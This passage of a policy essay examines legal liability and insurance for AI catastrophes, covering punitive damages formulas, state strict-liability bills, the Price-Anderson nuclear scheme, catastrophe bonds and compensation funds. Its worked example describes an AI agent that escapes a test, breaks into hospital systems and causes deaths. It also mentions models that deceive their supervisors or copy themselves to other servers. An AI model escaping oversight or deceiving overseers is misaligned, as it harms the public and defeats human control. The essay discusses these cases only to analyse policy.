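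The amount depends on two probabilities. Suppose experts conclude that a model had a 1 in 100 chance of being able to cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 1 in 10 chance of doing so if it could. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $1 billion. Suppose also that the same flaw had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller warning accident whose victims the developer could compensate.

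If the court added $1 billion to the damages after the warning accident, the developer would have only a 1 in 10 chance of ever paying it. Its average cost would be $100 million, a tenth of the risk it created. For the developer to face the whole $1 billion, the added award has to be ten times larger:

$1 trillion × 1/1,000 ÷ 1/10 = $10 billion

Weil gives a general formula for each plaintiff's share, *S*, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

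*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss.
- *CT* is the total compensable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

If the warning accident injures 1,000 people who lose $100,000 each, it does $100 million of harm. If the accident had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, *CT* is $10 million. With average values for the last two terms, each plaintiff receives $1 billion × $100,000 / $10 million, or $10 million, for a total of $10 billion.

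The last two terms make the award depend on the kind of accident. If precautions that halved the plaintiffs' injuries would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10 per cent, *EP* is 0.2. A developer would therefore owe much more for harm caused by a model deceiving its supervisors than for harm caused by an arithmetic error. Weil considers this weighting essential, because a developer might otherwise concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little to prevent a catastrophe.

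His clinical trial example doesn't account for the probability of the warning accident. He assumes 100 participants with losses of $100,000 each and a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $2 billion, so he awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages. That amount is right only if the warning accident was certain to happen. If it had a 1 in 10 chance, each participant should receive $200 million. His explanation of the formula is ambiguous on the same point, because he defines *CT* as expected harm but then describes estimating it as working out how much harm the system has actually done.

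The correction makes the awards very large. A developer with $20 billion in assets could just about pay the $10 billion award. If the warning accident had a 1 in 100 chance, the right award would be $100 billion, and the developer would go bankrupt long before paying it. For an expected loss of $1 billion, the award stays within this developer's assets, and so deters it fully, only if the chance of a warning accident is at least about 1 in 20.

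Weil accepts that his proposal would work badly if warning accidents were rare, or if developers expected them to be, though he sees no strong reason to think they will be rare. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports him to some extent, because a jury could reasonably have asked what else the agents might have done, but one incident does not show that every dangerous model would cause a warning accident first.

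### Obstacles in American law

Courts award punitive damages only against a defendant that acted with malice or recklessness, which would exclude most AI accidents. Weil also knows of no precedent for basing an award on harm that never occurred. He thinks state courts have the power to change the law on both points, but the change would have to apply to all punitive damages claims, not only those involving AI, so he expects legislation to be the more likely route. With legislation, developers would also know in advance what they could owe, whereas courts can act only after an accident and a lawsuit.

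A statute would still have to satisfy the U.S. Constitution. States have broad discretion over punitive damages, but the Due Process Clause forbids "grossly excessive" awards (Congressional Research Service, 2007). In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a punitive award 145 times the compensatory damages. It set no rigid limit, but indicated that few punitive awards ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

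Punitive damages are 200 times the compensation in Weil's clinical trial, and the $10 billion award is 100 times the compensation. If a court reduced the $10 billion to nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $900 million. With a 1 in 10 chance of paying, it would pay $90 million on average, or 9 per cent of the $1 billion risk.

The U.S. Supreme Court's later decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) may be harder to get around. Reviewing a $79.5 million award against a tobacco company, the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. Nearly everyone a $1 trillion catastrophe would have harmed is not part of the case, and none of them has suffered any harm.

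Weil's supporters could note that the court has compared punitive damages with "harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff", so a danger that never materialised can count. But one plaintiff's share of a worldwide disaster is small. They could also argue that the award only makes the developer bear a cost and does not punish it. That is Weil's purpose, but a court would have to accept that punitive damages were not a punishment.

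### Whether juries could price the risk

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could make these estimates. Accidents that reliably indicate a risk of catastrophe may be hard to identify, and juries would improvise figures that vary widely. Developers would struggle to tell which precautions would lower their awards, so they might decide that good lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety work. Trout would prefer the government to charge developers a fee before each training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk.

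Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody states it. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury knows how a particular system failed. The jury would have to use this knowledge carefully, because the award should reflect the risk a reasonable developer would have seen when training or releasing the model. Weil wants researchers to develop tests of what a model can do and is inclined to do, so that expert witnesses can offer more than opinion.

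He also argues that individual juries can be wrong as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This works less well when the errors are large, because bankruptcy limits what a developer pays on the highest awards without raising the lowest. If nine juries out of ten would award nothing and the tenth would award $100 billion, the average award is $10 billion. But a developer with $20 billion can't lose more than that, so it would pay only $2 billion on average.

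### The state bills

Legislators in Rhode Island have twice proposed strict liability for developers. Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor of the first bill, told the local news site What's Up Newp (2025) that it dealt with accidents in which an AI system does something harmful "that the user never intended".

Rhode Island bill *H 5224* (2025) would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million. However careful the developer had been, it would have been liable for injuries to people who were not using the model if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult did it. This liability would have applied only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

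The bill would have made a developer liable for its model much as an employer is liable for an employee. The court would have considered how carefully the model acted, regardless of how careful the developer had been. If a model examined a scan and missed a tumour that a competent radiologist would also have missed, the developer would have had a defence. Where a tort depended on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, the court would have presumed that the model had the same state of mind as a person who behaved that way, so the developer could not have defended itself by arguing that a model has no mind.

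The second Rhode Island bill, *H 8052* (2026), is broader in some ways and narrower in others. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), goes furthest, but only for very large accidents.

| | Rhode Island, 2025 | Rhode Island, 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train the largest models | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system | Those that train the largest models |
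| Harm covered | Injuries to non-users | Injuries to anyone | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| What the model must have done | A tort or crime, if a human had done it | The same | Caused the harm |
| If the user was to blame | No strict liability | No strict liability | Developer still liable |
| If the model did as well as a careful human | A defence to strict liability | A defence to every kind of claim | No defence |

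The 2026 Rhode Island bill could sometimes leave victims worse off than they are now. A developer that proves its model met the human standard has an "absolute defense", even to claims under existing law. A patient might therefore lose even if they could prove that the developer had tested its model carelessly. The bill also has no size threshold, so a small clinic that fine-tuned a model on its own records could become a developer and owe damages however careful it had been.

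The escaped agent in the example would easily meet the first Rhode Island condition, because a person who broke into hospital systems would be committing a crime. The second condition is less certain, because the developer was using the agent and could argue that it was the "user". Read literally, the condition would then rule out strict liability if the developer should have anticipated the escape. A court would probably reject an argument that rewarded the developer for ignoring a foreseeable danger, and the families could still sue for negligence.

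The Future of Life Institute's bill would avoid that problem and remove most of the developer's other protections. It declares developing, training and releasing the most powerful models abnormally dangerous, and it rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It also overrides contract terms that limit liability or require arbitration. The customer that lost $300 million could therefore recover more than its $2 million cap, if its loss counted as part of the catastrophe. It is less clear whether the businesses that lost $40 billion in trade could claim, because the bill's financial threshold refers to damage to property.

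None of these bills is close to becoming law. Committees held the 2025 Rhode Island bill and its Senate companion for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) and *SB 358* (2025). BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists the Senate version as dead from 20 June 2025. As of June 2026, LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) listed no action on the new bill since its introduction in February.

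In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced a near copy of the 2025 text, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It went back to the science and technology committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). An Illinois bill, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), would instead protect users, by making chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to them.

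The Rhode Island and New York bills and the Future of Life Institute's model include strict liability but not the punitive damages Weil proposes, so a developer would have to pay for harm it caused but not for a catastrophe it narrowly avoided.

### Objections

**Innovation.** Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argue that strict liability could hold back useful AI. Weil answers that it would stop a release only when the risks exceeded the benefits, but this is true only if the developer can charge for the benefits. If releasing the model in the first example immediately would also give the public $80 million of free benefits, and waiting were impossible, the release would bring society a net gain of $40 million, but strict liability would still prevent it. Weil would use grants, tax credits or prizes to reward the benefits, which works if the legislature provides them.

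Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it should protect if it raised the cost of insuring them by more than the added safety was worth. This concern is real for customers, who would probably pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices, but weaker for strangers, who pay the developer nothing.

Holding a careful developer liable when a customer deliberately misuses its model seems unfair. The Rhode Island bills avoid this by excluding harm that the user intended. The Future of Life Institute's bill has no such exclusion, so a developer could owe damages for a terrorist's attack. The best argument for that result is that terrorists cannot pay and developers can build safeguards. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites research suggesting that developers can usually prevent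 harm more cheaply than the companies operating their models, and that this advantage grows as models become more autonomous. That supports strict liability for an AI agent's own misconduct better than for a crime that a person planned.

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot withdraw them, and often cannot see who is using them. Ball notes that criminals can often remove such a model's safeguards cheaply. The Future of Life Institute would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. Critics could say that this would end the publication of powerful models, which help researchers and smaller companies. Supporters could answer that developers have more reason to consider mistakes before release if they cannot correct them afterward. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of the most capable open-weight models probably outweighed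 their added risks, but expected that this could change.

Liability cannot cover every harm that results from publishing an AI model. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes harm. No court would hold Meta liable for that harm, so Weil accepts that open models may need direct regulation.

Even under strict liability, a victim must prove which model caused the injury, and several companies may have shaped that model. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make all the large developers involved jointly liable. If one company trained a model and another, now bankrupt, made it more dangerous, a victim could collect all the damages from the first. This is hard on the first company, but otherwise the victim would lose part of the compensation. The bill excludes developers whose contribution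 was too remote to be a legal cause.

### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball would instead use the threat of lawsuits to encourage AI developers to accept private oversight. The government would authorise several private bodies, and each developer could choose whether to join one. The body would check that the developer met a higher standard of care than the law ordinarily requires. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

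Ball thinks fixed rules would soon be out of date because developers change their models almost weekly. Rules based on the size of a training run, like the threshold in the first Rhode Island bill, can also miss powerful models that developers improved by other means. He therefore proposes overseeing the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. A private body might require a developer to monitor its models for illegal requests, test their safeguards against attack, or let the government examine the models before release.

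Competition between the bodies is the most doubtful part of the proposal. It could produce better methods, but developers could also choose the most lenient body, much as they could have under the first version of California's SB 813. Ball proposes safeguards against this and would keep the bodies under government supervision. Virginia had enacted a measure on similar bodies, called "independent verification organizations", by August 2026, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The measure's title refers to a legislative commission on technology, so it may only order a study.

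The protection's effect on victims depends on the law it replaces. Under negligence, a developer that had met a higher standard of care would usually win anyway, so the protection would mostly save it legal costs. Under strict liability, victims of misuse would lose a claim they could otherwise have won, and the criminal who harmed them would rarely be able to pay.

Certification has the same weakness as negligence law, because a private body can check only the precautions someone has already thought of. Certification would not make a developer pay for the risk that remains.

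In the example, the families of the 200 dead could still sue a certified developer for negligence, because no customer had misused the agent. A legislature could therefore combine the two approaches by making developers strictly liable for accidents in their own tests and protecting certified developers from claims over customers' crimes. If uncertified developers were also strictly liable for misuse, they would have a much stronger reason to get certified than they do now.

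## Proposals for compulsory insurance, capped liability and compensation funds

Strict liability gives victims a claim, but the claim is worth little if the developer cannot pay. Other hazardous industries have the same problem, and legislatures have responded by requiring insurance, making the industry share large losses, or creating funds for victims. Many proposals for AI borrow from the American law on nuclear power.

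### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 so that victims of a nuclear accident would have a sure source of compensation and companies would be willing to build reactors. The act requires reactor owners to carry insurance and caps what they owe the public. It covers reactors licensed up to the end of 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

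Suppose an accident at one reactor does $10 billion of damage to the public. The money would come in this order:

1. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The requirement was $450 million until January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor, even though most of them had nothing to do with the accident. The most they can owe is about $158 million per reactor, so this layer can raise about $15 billion.
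3. If the damage exceeds both layers, owners can also have to pay a surcharge of 5 per cent. That brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. The industry's liability ends there. Congress must review the accident and decide whether to provide more.

Owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, and never more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so they could spread the $100 million over five years. Victims might not have to wait that long, because under the U.S. Code the regulator can ask Congress for an advance, which the owners repay with interest.

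The first layer of insurance is cheap. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2 per cent of its cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

No American nuclear accident has needed the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Insurers paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs. The emergency payments were quick, but litigation continued until 2003.

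### Exclusive liability and the waiver of defences

Reactor owners are liable for all the damages that courts award to the public after a nuclear accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Lawyers call this exclusive, or channelled, liability. Victims do not have to work out which company was to blame, and suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident.

Owners also lose most of their defences after a severe release of radiation, which the act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Under the 1966 wording, published by govinfo, the regulator may make them waive any argument about their own fault or the claimant's conduct, any immunity from suit, and some time limits. The standard insurance wording in the regulator's rules also waives the defence of an unforeseeable intervening cause, such as an act of God. An owner therefore could not escape liability by blaming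 an earthquake, but a victim would still have to prove that radiation caused their illness.

The waiver of defences under the US Price-Anderson Act applies only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares a nuclear accident extraordinary. The Commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident was not extraordinary, so people who sued over it could not rely on the waiver. A similar law for AI would need to define clearly which accidents qualify, or victims could spend years disputing whether the waiver applied.

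### War and exceptional natural disasters

International treaties on nuclear accidents also impose strict liability on the operator, but they keep a narrow force majeure defence. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 excuse an operator if armed conflict, civil war or insurrection directly caused the accident. Both originally also excused accidents directly caused by a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", unless national law provided otherwise. Governments removed the natural-disaster exception when they revised the treaties in 1997 and 2004, but it still applies in countries that never joined the revisions.

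Japan's nuclear compensation law has a similar exception. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant, the Japanese government maintained that the exception did not apply, and the operator had to pay. If one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded did not qualify, the exception gives operators little protection.

The 1992 convention on oil pollution makes the owner of a tanker strictly liable for a spill, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship. The owner owes nothing if it proves that the damage resulted from war or from a natural phenomenon of an "exceptional, inevitable and irresistible character", or that someone else caused all the damage on purpose. An international fund, paid for by companies that receive oil by sea, can then compensate victims of a natural disaster or sabotage, but not of war.

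These exceptions are much narrower than the force majeure clauses in developers' contracts, because they cover only a few named disasters, such as wars and storms, rather than any event beyond the company's reasonable control. An agent's escape from a test would not qualify. A developer would have a better argument if a foreign state had stolen the model and used it in an attack, but it could still have trouble showing that the theft amounted to war. The drug company Merck spent years in court with its insurers over NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia. A New Jersey appeals court held in 2023 that the insurers could not rely on their exclusion for warlike acts.

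The exception for deliberate acts by outsiders would suit AI poorly, because developers are supposed to protect their models from theft. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, and suggests the same rule for AI.

### Nuclear liability rules for AI

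In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposes that developers of the most advanced models should bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for Critical AI Occurrences, his term for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the people and systems affected (such as a power grid). The developer would lose most defences based on its lack of fault, but it could still argue that a claimant had failed to limit their losses.

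He argues for a cap because insurers would charge prohibitive premiums for unlimited cover, and because advanced AI may benefit the public in ways its developers are not paid for. He also doubts that a very high limit would improve safety, because he expects developers to respond to liability beyond roughly $200 billion by scaling back their work rather than taking more care.

Developers would have to insure this liability. One reason is that a company cannot lose more than it has. Trout also points to the "winner's curse". When nobody knows how large a risk is, the companies that go furthest are likely to be those that underestimate it most. An annual premium makes even an overconfident developer pay something for the risk before any accident.

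The escaped agent in the example would qualify as a critical occurrence under almost any definition. The families of the 200 dead would no longer have to prove that the developer had run its test carelessly, and the developer could not argue that the agent had been beyond its control. However, if a much richer cloud company had also been careless, exclusive liability would take away the families' right to sue it.

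### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can also make a company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect, for instance by inspecting their customers, paying for safety research or refusing to cover companies that take too few precautions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, though he says it did not fund the research.

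He first considers how careless companies would be without insurance. If a product injures its buyers, sales may fall, so the maker has a reason to improve it whatever its insurer does. People who are not customers cannot take their business elsewhere, so he expects insurers to do the most good where rare, very large accidents hurt them. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes.

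Trout thinks AI developers have several other reasons to spend too little on preventing such accidents:

- They are racing one another for market share.
- Competitors can copy the results of their safety research.
- One company's disaster would damage the reputation of the whole industry.
- Their founders tend to be optimists.
- They may expect the government to rescue them.

Insurers do not always correct these problems. They struggle with harm that appears decades later, as with asbestos, and with crimes, because criminals change their methods. They give more attention to a few large policies than to many small ones. Competing insurers may hesitate to pay for safety research that helps their rivals. Trout finds that specialised insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) have the best record.

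The pollution research he cites fits this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, but insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm.

If developers are liable only for negligence, a single insurer covering all of them could save money by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts judge negligence partly by what other companies do. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for every accident, so it has more to gain from better precautions.

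Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. A broad, shallow requirement would make many AI companies carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. He expects this to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own).

His preferred requirement would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models, and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover from a financially strong insurer, which could not be a captive (an insurer the developer owns). The insurer could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological and similar weapons.

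Insurers are unlikely to offer this willingly. Trout estimates from conversations with them that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit each year, and that cover much above $500 million might not be available. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to force insurers into a joint association if the developers do not. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost the developer in the example $200 million a year, or 1 per cent of its assets.

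Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the nuclear industry, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When managers at one company ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two senior executives lost their jobs. AI developers might not accept the same treatment, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. American electricity companies mostly served separate regions when they created the institute, so they could share safety information without helping a rival.

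### Pools, bonds, backstops and funds

The table compares these schemes with some alternatives.

| Scheme | Who pays first | Limit | Who bears the rest | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | The plant's insurer, then all reactor owners | About $16.3 billion | Victims, unless Congress pays | Owners have a reason to watch one another, but the cap weakens it |
| Trout's compulsory insurance | The developer's insurer | Around $2 billion of cover or more | The developer up to its cap, then victims | Good if one expert insurer can demand precautions |
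| Industry pool | All developers, after an accident | Whatever they must contribute | The responsible developer, then victims | Encourages monitoring, but careful companies pay for careless ones |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | The money raised | The developer, then victims | Weak, unless the price reflects the developer's precautions |
| Government backstop | Insurers, up to a set amount | Set by statute | Taxpayers, then victims | Depends on what the government demands in return |
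| Compensation fund | Developers, through contributions | The fund's balance | Victims | Weak if every developer pays the same rate |

A **catastrophe bond** lets a company borrow from investors on the condition that it keeps the money if a defined disaster happens. If a developer sold $5 billion of these bonds, the cash would be available immediately after an accident, whereas a pool has to collect it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used such bonds for earthquakes. Anyone can check an earthquake's magnitude, but it would be much harder to agree on a measurement that showed an AI catastrophe had occurred. Investors would also be taking on a risk that the borrower partly controls. The borrower would receive the money, so a statute would have to reserve it for victims.

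The best-known **government backstop** covers terrorism. American insurers used to cover terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. After the attacks of September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, they withdrew the cover or made it extremely expensive. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Congress created the backstop the following year. Under the 2019 renewal, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its relevant premiums from the previous year, and the government pays 80 per cent of the rest, up to an annual limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $5 billion in claims would pay $1.16 billion, and the government $3.84 billion.

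*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends something similar for AI. Private companies would bear the first layers of loss from a catastrophe, and the government would cover the excess. In return, the government could demand better security, more transparency or a share of the premiums. Without such conditions, a backstop would be open to the objection in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) that state support can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits.

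Some losses are too large for any insurer. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government charge a fee for the risk of such losses and return the money to the industry for research that reduces the risk. A matching formula would distribute the money, so the industry's own contributions would help decide which projects received it. The government, like insurers, could not compensate people for human extinction, but part of the fee's appeal is that charging it does not depend on anyone surviving to sue.

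A **compensation fund** can help people who could not win in court. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose "AI guarantee schemes" modelled on the funds that protect bank deposits. A scheme would pay when nobody is legally liable because the AI system's failure, or the harm it did, was unforeseeable. Victims would therefore receive something even if a developer had successfully argued that nobody could have predicted the accident. The scheme would also pay where a lawsuit would be too complicated or expensive. Anyone who accepted a payment would give up the right to sue.

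All developers would have to pay into the fund in advance, and riskier ones would pay more. If membership were voluntary, the least reliable companies would be the most likely to join. The fund would suit many moderate accidents better than one enormous one. In 2020 Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought a crisis large enough to exhaust such a fund was a very remote possibility, which is harder to accept now. Six developers each paying in $500 million a year would take 20 years to save $60 billion.

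Trout expects national compensation funds to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance. He cites the American fund for oil spills, whose main income is a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a reckless one. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's risk-based contributions would answer this objection if someone can measure the risk.

### Who would pay for a $60 billion loss

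If Congress copied the nuclear law exactly, including the $16.3 billion cap, the victims in the example would receive 27 cents for each dollar they lost. Without such a law they would receive between 15 and 34 cents, depending on how badly the developer's bankruptcy went, so the law could leave them better or worse off.

Sharing the cost would also be harder for AI developers than for reactor operators. With 95 reactors, operators pay at most about $166 million per reactor, including the surcharge. If only six developers had to raise the same second layer, each would owe about $2.5 billion.

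Suppose the developer had $2 billion of insurance, as Trout suggests, and a liability cap above $60 billion. If the victims ranked ahead of other creditors and the developer's assets kept their value, the victims could collect $22 billion, or 37 cents on the dollar. That is only slightly more than the 34 cents they could collect with $500 million of insurance, so the main benefit of a $2 billion policy would have to be preventing the accident.

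If five other developers contributed $3 billion each, the total would rise to $37 billion, and the government or the victims would bear the remaining $23 billion. If the statute excluded the $40 billion of purely financial losses, the developer and its insurer could cover the other $20 billion, and the other developers would pay nothing.

A legislature would also have to decide whether to draw first on the developer's own assets or on its competitors' contributions. After a $10 billion accident, the $2 billion policy would leave $8 billion unpaid. If all six developers shared this equally, the one responsible would owe about $1.3 billion. If it had to use its own assets first, it would owe all $8 billion. Using its own assets first gives the developer a much stronger reason to be careful, but also makes bankruptcy more likely.

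### Objections and replies

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. The damage from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability does not limit the harm itself.

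Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability, so a limit well above what the developer could pay does not reduce what victims receive. That is right for the developer in the example, but a developer rich enough to pay for the whole $60 billion accident would save $43.7 billion if its liability stopped at $16.3 billion. To avoid this, a cap for AI would have to rise with the developer's wealth.

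Another objection is that **insurers do not understand AI**. Most people who understand it work for the developers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) judges whether a risk is insurable by six criteria adapted from Baruch Berliner's 1982 list. They include whether losses happen by chance, whether the largest possible loss has a limit, and whether both sides can accept the premium. A statute can set that limit by capping liability, but insurers would still need another way to estimate how likely an AI agent is to escape.

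Insurers have sometimes judged new dangers well. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a later study of actual accidents found that the insurers were closer. Trout concludes that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they know about but cannot measure precisely, and very badly with dangers they have not thought of, such as the attacks of September 2001. Since the attack on Hugging Face, insurers know that an AI agent can escape, but they may not have thought of the next kind of AI accident.

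Finally, **premiums may not reflect how safe a developer is**. Insurers may be able to price only what they can easily check, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Trout answers that even a crude premium discourages developers from expanding too fast, and that insurers can refuse to cover developers that lack particular safeguards. Nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect plants, and the safety ratings behind their premiums correlate with the regulator's findings.

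But even an insurer that could measure the risk perfectly would care only about the losses it has to pay. If the developer in the example had a $2 billion policy, the $40 million precaution of cutting its test off from the internet would save the insurer only $1.8 million on average. The developer would save another $18 million under strict liability. Their combined savings would be less than half the cost of the precaution, so neither would pay for it.

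The $15 billion from competitors would bring the combined saving to about $33 million. That would justify spending $15 million on extra monitoring, which would halve the risk and save the group $18.5 million, but it would not justify complete disconnection. Disconnection would be worthwhile only if the companies involved had at least $44 billion at stake. If the government will bear the losses above $37 billion, it has a good reason to require disconnection.
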